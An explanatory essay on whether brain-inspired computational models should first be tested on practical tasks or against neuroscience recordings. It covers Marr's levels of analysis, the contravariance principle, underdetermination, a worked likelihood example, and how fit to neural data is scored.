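# Testing brain-inspired models: practical tasks or neuroscience data first?

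## The two tests and the two aims behind them

A brain model is a computer model of how some part of a nervous system works. Brain models range from simulations of the electrical behaviour of individual cells to neural networks that label photographs. Researchers use them to explain perception, movement and thought, and sometimes as a source of ideas for artificial intelligence. They test the models in two main ways. A neural test compares a model's structure or internal activity with measurements from real brains. A task test measures whether the model can do something, such as recognise objects, play a game or walk. Many projects run both, and researchers disagree mostly about which should come first and how useful each is without the other.

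Suppose a theorist proposes that every small patch of the cortex, the outer sheet of the mammalian brain, runs the same learning procedure. She can write the procedure as a program, show it the videos that a laboratory showed to mice, and look for the program's signals in the recordings of the mice's brain activity. Or she can give it labelled pictures and see whether it learns to name new ones. The recordings may fit several rival theories about equally well, and the program may name pictures by a method that no animal uses. The test she runs first will determine which theories she rejects early.

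### Five kinds of brain model

Detailed cell simulations copy the biological parts. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* (2025) describes a model of the whole mouse cortex, run on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, with almost ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses (the contacts between neurons) and 86 connected regions. The model tracks ion flows and voltages in many compartments of each cell. The cortex in the published animation is at rest, so it performs no task. Anton Arkhipov, who worked on the project, cautioned in GeekWire that a simulation can run successfully even if it omits or misrepresents much of the biology.

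Theories of cortical function start from a claim about what the cortex computes, and they simplify the cells or leave them out. One example is Jeff Hawkins's theory that each of many small columns of cortex learns its own models of whole objects.

Task-trained networks are artificial neural networks trained only to perform a task. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. Training adjusts the weights, often millions of them, until the outputs are right. Researchers compare the network with the brain after training.

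Brain foundation models, large networks that learn from brain recordings to predict further recordings, reverse that order. Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, trained the central part of such a network on more than 900 minutes of responses to natural video from about 66,000 neurons in eight mice. They then froze that part and fitted only the outer parts to new mice. With less than 30 minutes of data from each new mouse, the network was as accurate as networks trained from scratch on more than an hour of data from one animal. d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2026) did something similar with over 1,000 hours of brain scans from 720 people who took in video, sound and language.

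Connectome models start from a connectome, a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) used only the wiring of the fruit fly's visual system to predict that six cell types take part in seeing form and encode the local orientation of what the fly sees. He left the predictions to be checked with later recordings. An earlier project, *A Single-Cell Level and Connectome-Derived Computational Model of the Drosophila Brain*, estimated a network of 20,089 neurons and 1,044,020 synapses from images of fly neurons and compared it with a copy whose connections had been shuffled. The shuffled copy is a control model, a deliberately wrong or random model that researchers run to see whether it passes the same test.

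### What researchers can measure

Electrodes in or near neurons record the electrical pulses of individual cells with precise timing, but only at the few spots where the electrodes sit. Calcium imaging films neurons that carry a fluorescent marker of activity. Its signal is slower than the pulses, but it can record very large numbers of individual cells. Wang and colleagues used it to record about 135,000 neurons in 14 awake mice. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) works in healthy people and can cover the whole brain. It measures activity indirectly, through changes in blood flow and oxygen, as The Decoder's *Meta's new AI model predicts how your brain reacts* explains. Its resolution is around a millimetre, and a cubic millimetre of cortex holds tens of thousands of neurons.

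Mapping the wiring and the shapes of cells destroys the tissue, which limits how much neural activity researchers can record first. In MICrONS, a dataset that links recordings of more than 70,000 mouse neurons to their nanometre-scale anatomy, each recording experiment yielded between 33 and 53 minutes of training data.

Researchers can use one of these methods to make up for the limits of another. Brain imaging found patches of cortex in people and monkeys that respond to faces, which electrode studies had missed because they sample so few places. Researchers then aimed electrodes at the patches and found them dense with face-selective neurons. In *Cognitive computational neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018) count this among the field's solid results but note that it had not produced a definitive model of how the brain recognises a face. Modellers who use such data usually report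 neural predictivity, which measures how well a model's internal activity, after a fitted mapping, predicts recorded responses to new stimuli.

### Marr's three levels

The vision scientist David Marr gave the field its standard vocabulary for describing what a model can get right. Marr (1982) argued that fully understanding an information-processing device requires understanding it at three levels, and used a supermarket cash register as his example.

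The computational level covers what the device does and why. A cash register adds because of what people expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the total stays the same if the goods are rung up in a different order or paid for in two separate piles, and returning an item cancels its price. These conditions define addition mathematically, so no other operation would satisfy them.

The algorithmic level covers how the device represents the numbers and what procedure it uses to combine them. The register might use ordinary decimal digits and carry from right to left, or it might use binary. The hardware level covers the physical parts. A child with a pencil may follow the same carrying procedure as a register made of wires and transistors. Marr's other example was a machine that plays perfect noughts and crosses and is built from Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set.

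A task test mainly provides evidence about the computational level. If a cash register totals a thousand varied baskets correctly, it almost certainly adds, but the totals don't show whether it uses binary or decimal, or gears or transistors. Similarly, a program that names objects in new photographs has captured roughly the right relation between images and names, at least for photographs of that sort.

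Neural tests start from the other end, with data about the brain. Marr tied anatomy to the hardware level and recordings of neurons mostly to that level too, though he allowed that recordings can help show which representations a brain uses. He urged extreme caution about inferring algorithms from recordings before one knows what information the brain needs to represent. He argued that someone who studies only feathers will not understand how birds fly, because feathers make sense only in the light of aerodynamics.

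Marr thought psychophysics, the measurement of how perception changes with the stimulus, gave the best evidence about the algorithmic level, because different algorithms fail in different ways when conditions get hard. He and Tomaso Poggio designed an algorithm for matching the images from the two eyes, but evidence from human perception persuaded them that the brain does not use it. Similar evidence favoured their second algorithm, which was based on the same computational theory. So a task test can provide evidence about the algorithm if it scores a model on whether it fails where people fail, but not if it scores only success.

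Marr also objected to using task performance as the only test, complaining that artificial intelligence researchers had for far too long accepted a program that carried out a task as a theory of that task.

The number of levels in Marr's scheme is partly a matter of choice. His earlier paper, *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (1976), listed four. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that algorithm and hardware are hard to distinguish in neural networks, and that some advocates of these networks doubt whether many aspects of human behaviour have a functional explanation. Kriegeskorte and Douglas add that Marr took his inspiration from computers, which engineers design to follow an algorithm exactly. Evolution did not have to design brains this way, so a brain's behaviour may not separate cleanly from its cells. If they are right, a neural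 test constrains the algorithm more than Marr expected.

Still, most of the field accepts that a full explanation joins all three levels. According to *A Critical Perspective on Neural Mechanisms in Cognitive Neuroscience* (2023), the disagreement is over how to reach that explanation, and each subfield leans towards its own level.

### Explaining the brain and building intelligence

Modellers disagree over tests partly because they have different aims. Some want to know how brains work, while others want to build a machine that does what brains do. Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like artificial intelligence, argued in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* (2020) that the second aim is much easier to achieve. AGI is artificial general intelligence, a machine with roughly the breadth of human abilities.

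Byrnes begins by arguing that biological mechanisms can be obscure. In a 1996 experiment, Adrian Thompson used simulated evolution to design an electronic circuit of 37 logic gates. The circuit worked, but it used its components in ways no engineer would choose, and it behaved differently on nominally identical chips. Byrnes expects evolved brains to be full of such tricks. His biological example is the stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of about thirty neurons in crabs and lobsters. Researchers have its complete wiring and decades of recordings but still cannot fully explain how it works. Byrnes takes this example from the book *The Idea of the Brain* and has not checked its references.

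The ganglion's function, however, is simple. It produces a rhythm, which Byrnes points out he can do in one line of code. He argues more generally that animals survive by exploiting regularities in their surroundings, so if a circuit does something useful, it should be possible to understand what it does and why that helps, and a programmer should be able to write ordinary code that does the same. The builder needs only the useful part of the relation between inputs and outputs.

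He is most confident of this for the neocortex, the large, fairly uniform sheet that makes up most of the human cortex. He describes it as learning patterns in inputs, outputs and rewards, building a predictive model, and using that model to choose outputs that bring more reward. He is much less sure about the brainstem and hypothalamus, where he places inborn reactions. Evolution would keep an instinct that helped in 500 situations and hurt in 499, even if it had no simple explanation.

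Byrnes's one-line rhythm shows why the choice of test depends on a model's purpose. The line of code passes the only test it needs to pass as a machine component, but it is useless as an account of the lobster's ganglion, and any comparison with the real neurons would show this immediately.

The argument is weaker for the neocortex than for the lobster. A rhythm is a narrow function that everyone can specify in advance, but Byrnes's description of the neocortex leaves open the hard part, which is how it learns and plans. He calls his own optimism a "not-terribly-justified gut feeling". He also thinks progress comes from people who combine neuroscience with psychology and a knowledge of useful algorithms, so he treats brain data more as a source of ideas than as a test of models.

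Readers objected in the comments under the post, most sharply to Byrnes's remark that the key principles of human intelligence would be easier to understand than those of a microscopic worm with 100 neurons. One commenter replied that he was not comparing like with like, since the human brain is hundreds of millions of times larger and is harder to understand at any given level of detail. Byrnes agreed, and clarified that by human intelligence he meant a known list of abilities, such as conversation and invention. For the worm he meant everything its nervous system does that aids survival and reproduction, including quirks that matter once in a dozen generations. He accepted that explaining one named behaviour of the worm would be far easier than explaining human intelligence. His main point still stands, but the title's "infinitely easier" depends on a very demanding standard for understanding.

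The same commenter thought that brain-like systems would eventually need hardware whose units communicate in brief pulses, or spikes, as neurons do, to be affordable and compact. Byrnes answered that a computer could use about 10,000 times as much energy as a brain before its electricity cost as much as paying a worker his local minimum wage. He put the chance that the first specialised chip for a human-level algorithm would use spikes below 10%.

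Another reader suggested, conversely, that if Byrnes needs only Marr's upper two levels, psychological experiments might provide most of the evidence he needs and neuroscience rather little. Byrnes said he had seen no compelling case of anyone getting from psychology to a working algorithm without considering how the brain is built, and the reader responded with three recent papers. Byrnes's better reply was that a builder wants the learning procedure, but adults' behaviour mostly reflects what they have already learned, and infants' behaviour mostly reflects what is inborn.

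*Computational Foundations of Natural Intelligence* (2017) treats the two aims as a single project, which will have succeeded when synthetic brains fully reproduce the adaptive behaviour of biological ones. That standard is a very broad task test that would be hard to pass by accident, though Byrnes's argument suggests that a machine could come close with mechanisms quite unlike an animal's.

### Newell's complaint and the call to combine the tests

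The demand that a theory of the mind be able to perform a task is older than the present dispute. In *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win* (1972, though Kriegeskorte and Douglas date it to 1973), Allen Newell responded to a symposium of experimental psychologists whose work he admired. He listed 59 phenomena that the field had discovered and 24 either-or questions that it was using them to settle, such as whether people process items one after another or all at once. He could not see how the results would add up, even after another thirty years of equally good papers. Psychologists had already written some hundreds of papers over 18 years on how people report sounds that arrive in both ears together, and the question remained open.

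Newell argued that people can do the same laboratory task by many different methods, so a theory that describes only some of the steps leaves room for another explanation of any result. Flow diagrams did not help because they were too incomplete to run and so could not perform the task.

Newell proposed three remedies. Psychologists could build complete models that carry out the experimental task. They could take one complex activity, such as chess, and explain all of it. Or they could write a single program that performs many small experimental tasks, perhaps a whole standard intelligence test. Newell wanted measurement alongside performance. He praised a model of mental multiplication by Donald Dansereau, who had estimated its half-dozen or more timing parameters in separate small experiments instead of adjusting them to fit the final result. Newell thought that requiring a model to do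 the whole task would tie the experiments together.

Kriegeskorte and Douglas applied the complaint to neuroscience. They argued that brain-imaging researchers had started their own game of twenty questions by asking which region handles which function. Later methods map how regions interact or read out what information a region holds, but they describe the brain's activity without performing the task it serves. A model may also predict a region's responses well but leave out how the brain recognizes a face from light on the retina, because it relies on information the animal lacks, such as a human-supplied "face" label. Kriegeskorte and Douglas call this an oracle model.

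They therefore wanted models that perform cognitive tasks using components that neurons could plausibly implement, and they wanted experimenters to test those models against both brain and behavioural data. They say that rich brain measurements become useful for choosing among models once those models "pass the first test" of performing some function that helps the organism survive and reproduce. They accept that better instruments have driven discovery in the past, but point out that Galileo had Copernicus's theory to guide him when he interpreted what his telescope showed.

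Doerig, Sommers, Kriegeskorte and colleagues later described a less strictly ordered routine in *The neuroconnectionist research programme* (2023). Modellers build biological detail into a network, train it, compare it with neural and behavioural data, and then build the next one. Doerig and colleagues doubt that copying every molecule of a brain would bring understanding, since one person's brain does not explain another's.

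Kriegeskorte and Douglas's order makes good sense for object recognition, where the task is easy to state and most programs fail it. It is harder to apply to a small circuit whose contribution to behaviour is unknown, where Seung's approach of predicting function from wiring may be the only option. The order also assumes that requiring models to do the task eliminates many wrong ones. Whether it does depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more often a right model passes the test than a wrong one.

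## What passing each test can show in principle

A wrong model can pass a task test because very different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, a problem called underdetermination. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) gives an example from central pattern generators, small circuits, such as the lobster's ganglion, that produce rhythms. Modellers can give the simulated cells widely different conductances, which set how easily ions cross the cell membrane, and still get similar behaviour. In another biological system, researchers found an astronomical number of networks that fitted the data, and only 3% of them were more robust than the natural one. The paper recommends studying all the models that fit, partly because comparing them can reveal what evolution was selecting for.

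### Splitting behaviour into two steps

Suppose a brain region turns an input x, such as an image, into a pattern of activity f(x), and the rest of the brain turns that pattern into behaviour, g(f(x)). A modeller builds her own versions, F and G. If G(F(x)) differs from the animal's behaviour for some input, then at least one of F and G is wrong, however well they seemed to match recordings. The ability to detect such errors is a good argument for running task tests.

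If the model behaves correctly, though, F may still be wrong. For any reversible transformation h, the modeller could make F produce h(f(x)) and make G undo h before doing what g does. The model would then behave exactly like the animal on every input, although F is not f. In Marr's cash register, h could be the switch from decimal to binary.

The argument for task tests also covers only complete models. A model of the retina has no G, so it can't name a face, but neither can a retina on its own. And when a complete model misbehaves, the argument shows that it contains a mistake but not where. Recordings help locate the mistake, because a neural test compares F with f directly. However, the test usually fits a mapping between them first, and a linear mapping will cancel out any linear h, so two models that differ only by a linear h will get much the same score.

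### Harder tasks, fewer mechanisms

A modeller's freedom to choose h, or a wholly different mechanism, may depend on the task. Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, argued that fewer mechanisms can solve a harder task, and named this the contravariance principle. They call task A harder than task B if every system that solves A also solves B, so A has no more solutions than B. Their example compares a network that sorts real photographs into 1,000 categories with one that tells two simple shapes apart on a grey background, which almost any system can do.

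Experimenters tend to strip a task down to its simplest version and study that thoroughly before moving on. Cao and Yamins think this leads to confusing results, because a simple task has many different solutions and data from it will fit them all. They therefore recommend starting with a demanding task from the animal's natural life and using networks only just large enough to solve it.

Cao and Yamins acknowledge that the principle is a tautology. Their advice depends on a stronger claim, that hard tasks have few solutions and that these resemble one another. The definition doesn't guarantee this. If a hundred mechanisms solve B and only ten of them solve A, the ten may still include the two most different mechanisms of the hundred. The claim is empirical, and their evidence for it comes from vision. Many approaches to object recognition failed. The one that worked resembled what evolution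 had produced, though engineers had developed it with little interest in neuroscience.

They also say the claim should fail when an animal's ancestors faced an easy goal with several workable solutions. Historical accident or the limits of development may then have determined which solution evolved, so there is no particular reason to expect a model trained on that goal to resemble the brain.

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, proved a version of the principle for artificial neural networks. They consider two layered networks in which each unit applies a fixed function to its summed input, such as replacing negative sums with zero. They call two layers weakly aligned if a linear map plus a constant shift converts one layer's activity into the other's. The layers are strongly aligned if their individual units match one to one, apart from rescaling.

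Yamins and Nayebi's first theorem shows that weak alignment implies strong alignment if the task is hard enough. It assumes that the two networks are weakly aligned both before and after one layer's fixed function. A function that cuts off at zero puts a kink in a unit's response where its summed input crosses zero. A linear map can't remove a kink, so the kinks in the two networks must coincide, which matches particular units in one network to particular units in the other. This applies only to units the task uses, meaning units whose input crosses zero during the task and whose output matters to the next layer. They therefore measure difficulty by m, the smallest number of used units with which a network of that design can solve the task. In a layer of d units, at least a fraction m/d must have a counterpart in the other network. For example, if the task requires at least 60 used units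 in a layer of 100, at least 60% of the units match.

The other main theorem assumes less, requiring only that the two networks are weakly aligned at the last layer compared. If neither network has redundant units, a disagreement in an earlier layer would carry through to the last one. Agreement at the last layer therefore implies agreement in the layer before it, and so on back through the network. This is called zippering.

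The theorems limit h. Nayebi had already shown that two minimal systems that do the same tasks almost perfectly must be related by a reversible map, but that map could be arbitrarily complicated. Under the new result, the map for these networks can only relabel and rescale the units.

Whether this applies to brains depends on assumptions that Yamins and Nayebi leave for future work. The networks must be minimal. Yamins and Nayebi speculate that evolution favours minimal brains because spare cells use energy, but brains often keep working after losing cells, which suggests a fair amount of redundancy. The proof also allows exceptions for a vanishingly small set of connection strengths, and nobody has shown that learning avoids that set. Real networks agree only approximately at the last layer, and the error can grow by some factor with each layer back. Yamins and Nayebi haven't calculated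 these factors, but if each were 2, a 1% mismatch at the last layer could become 32% five layers earlier.

An experiment they cite provides some independent support. Ann Huang and colleagues trained recurrent networks, in which activity feeds back into the network, from different random starting points. On harder tasks, the networks' dynamics became more alike even as their connection strengths became more different. This is evidence for convergence among artificial networks of one family, and the theorems are also limited to that case.

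### Skills the brain did not evolve for

Elber-Dorozko objects in *Can neuroscientists ask the wrong questions?* that training a model on a task will reveal the brain's method only if the brain has a sub-system dedicated to that task. She imagines a scientist who has never seen a light bulb, notices that it gives off heat, and explains it with a model of a radiator. The radiator heats just as well, and both warm up when connected to electricity. But the bulb gets hot because of how it makes light, and a model designed only to give off heat won't show this.

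Her main human example is chess. Brains did not evolve to play it, so people must play with machinery that evolved for other purposes, and it would be astonishing if that machinery worked like Deep Blue, the computer built to beat chess champions. Similarly, a model of human swimming optimised only to move through water would end up looking like a fish, because, unlike a human, it would not also need to walk. Even an ability that helped our ancestors, such as telling zebras from tigers, can be too narrow a training target, since a network trained only on that distinction could call everything black and white a zebra.

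Cao and Yamins can accept the zebra case, since sorting two animals is an easy task and they expect easy tasks to have many solutions. Elber-Dorozko's chess example is a harder case for them, because chess is surely difficult, yet people and Deep Blue seem to play it differently. They could reply that contravariance compares systems with the same general architecture, and that Deep Blue, which searched through enormous numbers of positions, is nothing like a network of neurons. I think this reply works, but it means that facts about the brain's hardware have to narrow the set of candidate models before the task can.

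In *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, Whittington and Dorrell (2026) suggest that modellers may need only a little biology. They argue that a few simple biological facts, such as that neurons cannot fire at negative rates and have limited energy and space, combine with the demands of a task to produce models that predict responses down to single neurons. Each fact breaks a symmetry in the network. Without such facts, a modeller could, for example, rotate the activity of a whole layer without changing the behaviour, and this rotation is another instance of h.

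Elber-Dorozko later loosened her condition in *How etiology does, and how it should, shape modeling choices in neuroscience*. There she asks that the ability come from a distinct optimising process and allows that learning might count as one, though she expects most learned skills to depend on older perceptual and motor abilities. She also cites cases where modelling a single ability has worked. Certain birds locate sounds with brainstem neurons that compute the delay between a sound reaching one ear and the other, as the Jeffress model proposes, and part of the fly's brain tracks head direction with a ring attractor circuit.

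The two sides partly agree, since Cao and Yamins also want tasks that stand in for what brains evolved to do. They disagree about object recognition, which Cao and Yamins treat as the main example of such a task. Elber-Dorozko points out that the best-known study trained its network to name objects pasted onto unrelated backgrounds, whereas animals look around moving scenes in order to act. She grants that some tasks may be constraining enough anyway, but calls this an open empirical question. Such networks predict neurons' responses well, but she doesn't think this settles the question, because she thinks many wrong models would predict them too.

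### From prediction to mechanism

That doubt applies to neural tests in general. Guest and Martin (2023) put it in logical form in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*. They reconstruct a common argument: If a model correlates with human behaviour or brain data, then it does what humans do. This model correlates with human behaviour or brain data. Therefore, it does what humans do.

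The reasoning is valid, but Guest and Martin think that nobody really believes its opening premise. Anyone who did would also have to believe that a network that doesn't do what humans do won't correlate with human data. Yet some networks that correlate with human data will, unlike humans, label a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after a change to the pixels that people can't see. Researchers respond to such errors by saying that the network needs improving, not that it can't correlate with human data.

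Researchers do believe that a model that works like the brain will predict brain activity. A failed prediction therefore counts against a model, but a successful one doesn't prove that the model works like the brain, because other models might predict the same activity. Inferring that it does is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. *Computational Language Modeling and the Promise of In Silico Experimentation* applies this point to language. A network trained to guess the next word predicts brain activity during listening, but this doesn't show that the brain also works by guessing the next word, because the network's features might fit for some other reason.

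A dispute about sentence structure shows how two accounts can fit the same recordings. When people hear a steady stream of four-word sentences, their brain activity shows rhythms at one, two and four cycles per second, the rates of the sentences, phrases and words. Many took this as a sign that the brain builds sentences out of phrases. Stefan Frank and Jinbiao Yang then produced the same pattern from word2vec, a program that represents each word by a list of numbers derived from how people use it in text, with no step for building sentences. Their result shows that the rhythm doesn't require sentence structure, but *Inferring the nature of linguistic computations in the brain* warns against concluding that the brain doesn't use it.

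Guest and Martin are right as a matter of deductive logic. But all experimental support for a theory works this way: the theory predicts something, it happens, and scientists believe the theory a little more. Guest and Martin say in a footnote that they do not recommend applying deductive rules to inductive problems. A successful prediction supports a theory more when it would have been unlikely to succeed if the theory were false.

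Cao and Yamins answer that question with a version of the "no-miracles" argument from the philosophy of science. In an example they borrow from the philosopher Ronald Giere, Watson and Crick's model of DNA implied a particular pattern of spots on an X-ray photograph, and a molecule with a very different structure would probably not have produced it. Similarly, they argue, there are vastly more ways to mispredict neurons in the visual cortex than to predict them, so a network that predicts them without any training on neural data probably shares something important with the brain. As evidence that the prediction is difficult, they report that untrained networks, shallower networks and layers matched to the wrong brain area all did worse.

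However, a model can do worse than others and still pass. Yamins and Nayebi acknowledge that untrained networks often predict neurons' responses well above chance. If a model only has to predict better than chance, a great many wrong models pass, and the argument from miracles loses its force. A stricter pass mark, such as the NeuroAI Turing Test's requirement that a model match a brain as closely as individuals' brains match one another, should exclude more of them. Researchers can use recovery experiments, which run these comparisons on systems whose workings they already know, to measure how many wrong models still pass.

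How strongly even an excellent fit supports a model depends on what researchers knew beforehand. Elber-Dorozko remarks that a model predicting 99% of the variation in neural activity still would not persuade us that the brain was calculating the position of Mars relative to Neptune. She concludes that evolutionary considerations always matter. The same point can be made with prior probability, which is how likely a hypothesis was before the test. Suppose that was one in a million. A result 1,000 times more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false would raise its probability to only about one in a thousand.

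### Prediction and understanding

Chirimuuta (2018), in *Prediction versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience*, argues that we might learn less from a model that predicts the brain accurately than from a cruder one. Her main example is the decoder, a program that turns recordings from the motor cortex into movements of a cursor or robotic arm. For nearly three decades, researchers relied on a method from 1986. It assumes that each neuron has a preferred direction of movement, that its firing falls off as the cosine of the angle between the movement and that direction, and that the preferred directions are evenly spread. The program combines these preferred directions into one movement.

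Researchers now believe that the cosine rule and the even spread are both false, but the method worked surprisingly well, partly because users' brains adjusted to its bias. It is also easy to reason about, because anyone who knows the rule can tell roughly, without calculating, what will happen if the neurons that prefer leftward movement stop firing. Artificial neural networks are far more accurate, but even their makers often can't follow how they reach a particular prediction. Chirimuuta takes her standard for understanding from the philosopher Henk de Regt, who holds that scientists understand a theory when they can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. By that standard, a simple and partly false model can provide more understanding than an accurate one.

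*Scientific understanding across disciplines* (2026) points out that the standard comes from physics, where models draw on fundamental theories. Neuroscience has many models but no such theory, so it is unclear how the standard applies. Cao and Yamins propose a different kind of understanding, which comes from knowing why a system has the form it does. Their example is V1, the first visual area of the cortex. A short formula describes V1 neurons as detectors of edges at various angles and widths, and its implications are easy to see. An early layer of a deep network trained to recognise objects predicts the same neurons better but has no short formula. Cao and Yamins concede that the network is harder to grasp, but it suggests that V1 responds as it does because it has to serve as the front end of a system that recognises objects.

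The answer depends on the contravariance argument, because if several mechanisms could have served as that front end, the task does not explain why the brain has this one. The answer also helps little with brain foundation models, such as the mouse network of Wang and colleagues, which learn from recordings and have no task that would explain their form. *Integrative neurocybernetic modeling in the era of large-scale neuroscience* (2026) treats the tension between prediction and understanding as central to the current debate over these models. It contrasts them with a small circuit model of decision-making, in which a researcher can weaken the inhibition, see how the circuit then weighs evidence, and learn from cases where the real circuit reacts differently.

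Chirimuuta's point gives no reason to prefer task tests to neural tests, since a network can pass both and remain opaque. It does give a reason to keep investigating after a network scores high on either. Ordinary statistical language makes it easy to stop too soon. *On using deep neural networks as models of sensory systems*, an excerpt from a doctoral dissertation defended in 2020, points out that researchers call variance "explained" when they mean only that a model can predict it.

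### A worked example

Some invented numbers can illustrate how much evidence a pass provides and what difference the order of the tests makes. Suppose there are 10,000 candidate models of some brain function, and 500 of them (5%) are right. Right models pass either test 90% of the time, while wrong models pass the task test 60% of the time and the neural test 30% of the time. Suppose also that the tests are independent, so a wrong model that passes one is no more likely to pass the other.

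| Tests passed | Right models left | Wrong models left | Chance that a surviving model is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 500 | 9,500 | 5% |
| Task test | 450 | 5,700 | 7.3% |
| Neural test | 450 | 2,850 | 13.6% |
| Both, in either order | 405 | 1,710 | 19.1% |

The likelihood ratio is 90/60, or 1.5, for the task test and 90/30, or 3, for the neural test. The odds that a model is right start at 1 to 19, and each pass multiplies them by the ratio for that test. Because the order of multiplication doesn't matter, a model that passes both tests has a 19.1% chance of being right whichever test comes first.

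The neural test does better here only because I assumed better numbers for it. If contravariance holds for a harder task, so that wrong models pass it just 10% of the time, passing that one task test raises the chance that a model is right to 32%. Nobody has measured these rates for real brain models in general. The dissertation similarly argues that each test rules out part of the space of possible models, and that no one can say in advance whether task performance or biological realism will rule out more. It therefore supports having some researchers start with task performance and others with biological realism, and cites simulations of scientific communities in which a variety of strategies protected against the ineffective ones.

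The order does affect the total work. Running the task test first sends 6,150 models on to the neural test, while running the neural test first sends only 3,300 on to the task test. With these numbers, starting with the task test takes less work if testing a model on the task takes less than about 57% of the work of testing it against neural data. That will often be true, because a modeller can score a program on stored photographs in an afternoon, whereas new recordings from animals take far longer. Where good recordings are already public, starting with the neural test may take less work.

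The weakest assumption is that the two tests are independent. Yamins and Nayebi show that across many models of vision, hearing and language, the ones that do better at their task also tend to predict the brain better. Some of these models may be closer to the truth, but wrong models may also tend to pass both tests together. If 45% of the wrong models that pass the task test also pass the neural test, the chance that a model passing both is right drops from 19.1% to 13.6%. That is the same as the chance after passing the neural test alone, so the task test would add nothing.

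### When an unfinished model fails

In the same example, a model that fails the task test has a 1.3% chance of being right, down from 5%. This assumes that the models are finished. A correct theory of the cortex may still produce a program that can't recognise a cup, because its makers haven't worked out how the eyes move or how the cortex exchanges signals with deeper parts of the brain. In the earlier notation, F is right but G is unfinished.

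If unfinished programs pass a task test 5% of the time when the theory behind them is right and 4% when it is wrong, a failure lowers the chance that the theory is right only from 5% to 4.95%. Task tests do more harm when modellers compare unfinished theories with finished products. If wrong but well-engineered networks pass 60% of the time and right but unfinished theories pass 5%, starting with a task test eliminates 475 of the 500 right theories and keeps 5,700 wrong models. A neural test of the one region that a theory covers could keep many of those 475, because passing it doesn't require G.

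Doerig and colleagues explain the logic with an observation that the physicist Pierre Duhem made in 1906. A theory predicts something only together with auxiliary assumptions, so a failed prediction shows that the theory or one of the assumptions is false, but not which. When planets strayed from the paths that Newton's laws implied, astronomers looked for an unseen planet before they questioned the laws. Doerig and colleagues likewise treat the panda misclassified as a gibbon as a sign that current networks lack some mechanism of human vision, and as a guide to building the next network.

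Guest and Martin's complaint about double standards has some force against this. If modellers can always blame an assumption when their network fails, the tests it passed never put it at much risk. Doerig and colleagues' safeguard comes from the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who judged a research programme by whether it keeps producing new predictions that turn out true. Newton's laws eventually gave way to general relativity, after astronomers accumulated evidence that they could not explain by adjusting other assumptions. But Lakatos's standard applies to decades of work, so it is little help to someone deciding this year whether to drop a model. A modeller can make a single test more informative by stating beforehand which parts of the model she considers finished and which behaviour those parts should be enough to produce.

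## How fit to brain recordings is measured

A laboratory might record 200 neurons in one region of a monkey's visual cortex, while the part of a model that represents the region might have 5,000 units. Nobody knows in advance which unit, if any, corresponds to which neuron. To score the model, researchers must either fit a mapping from its units to the neurons or use a comparison that doesn't need one.

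### Neural predictivity step by step

Neural predictivity relies on a mapping fitted to neural recordings. For *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons*, researchers used calcium imaging to record 29,608 neurons in V1 of six mice. They showed the mice between 32,440 and 52,868 natural images at 7.5 images per second. They repeated 500 of the images ten times each and set these aside for testing.

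Next, the modeller runs the same images through the model and stores the activity of every unit. She then predicts each neuron's response to an image as a weighted sum of those activities:

predicted response = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

x₁ to xₖ are the activities of the model's k units for that image. The modeller fits the weights w and the constant b separately for each neuron, using only the training images. With 5,000 units and 1,000 training images, infinitely many sets of weights would reproduce the training responses exactly, including the noise, and most of them would predict new images badly. Ridge regression reduces this problem by penalising large weights. Partial least squares first reduces the units to a few combinations that vary together with the neural responses, then fits weights only to those.

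The modeller then applies the fitted weights to the test images and correlates the predicted responses with the recorded ones, which gives one correlation per neuron. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (Feather, Khosla and colleagues, 2025) recommends reporting the median across neurons, so that a few extreme cells don't dominate the score.

The last step is to correct for noise. A neuron responds a little differently each time the animal sees the same image, and a model that receives only the image can't predict that variation. Feather and colleagues divide the raw correlation by the square root of the product of two reliabilities, the internal consistency and the mapping consistency. The internal consistency is how well a neuron's responses in one half of the repeats match its responses in the other half. The mapping consistency is how well the predictions match when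 the modeller fits the mapping separately to each half. It is included because noise in the training data also distorts the mapping's weights. If the raw correlation is 0.45, the internal consistency 0.45 and the mapping consistency 0.8, the divisor is √0.36, or 0.6, and the corrected score is 0.75.

Other groups report the share of variance that a model predicts. The V1 study used the fraction of explainable variance explained, which leaves out variance that doesn't repeat from one showing of an image to the next. If 40% of a neuron's variance repeats and the model predicts 30% of the total variance, the fraction is 75%. The study also analysed only the 14,504 of 29,608 neurons that responded reliably to the test images. This is common practice, since nobody can judge a prediction for a cell whose responses never repeat, but the score then describes only about half the recorded cells.

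### Comparing similarities instead

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) avoids the mapping. The researcher takes two images, say a cat and a dog, and measures how much the patterns of neural activity they evoke differ, often as one minus the correlation between the patterns. She does this for every pair of images, so 100 images give 4,950 dissimilarities. She then repeats the procedure with the model's units and correlates the two lists. The score is high if pairs of images that evoke similar patterns in the brain also evoke similar patterns in the model.

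The numbers of neurons and units no longer matter, so a researcher can compare a network with a monkey's electrode recordings or a person's brain scan in the same way. RSA is also a stricter test than regression. Suppose a network represents the difference between animals and vehicles faintly and the colour of the background strongly, while the brain does the opposite. A regression can give the faint signal a large weight, so the network will predict the neurons well. In RSA, the background colour will dominate the network's dissimilarities, and its score will be low.

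However, RSA is dominated by whatever produces the largest differences in activity. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault notes in *Platonic Representations in visual cortex* (2026) that a network may contain many other dimensions that each carry little variance, which a measure weighted by variance barely detects.

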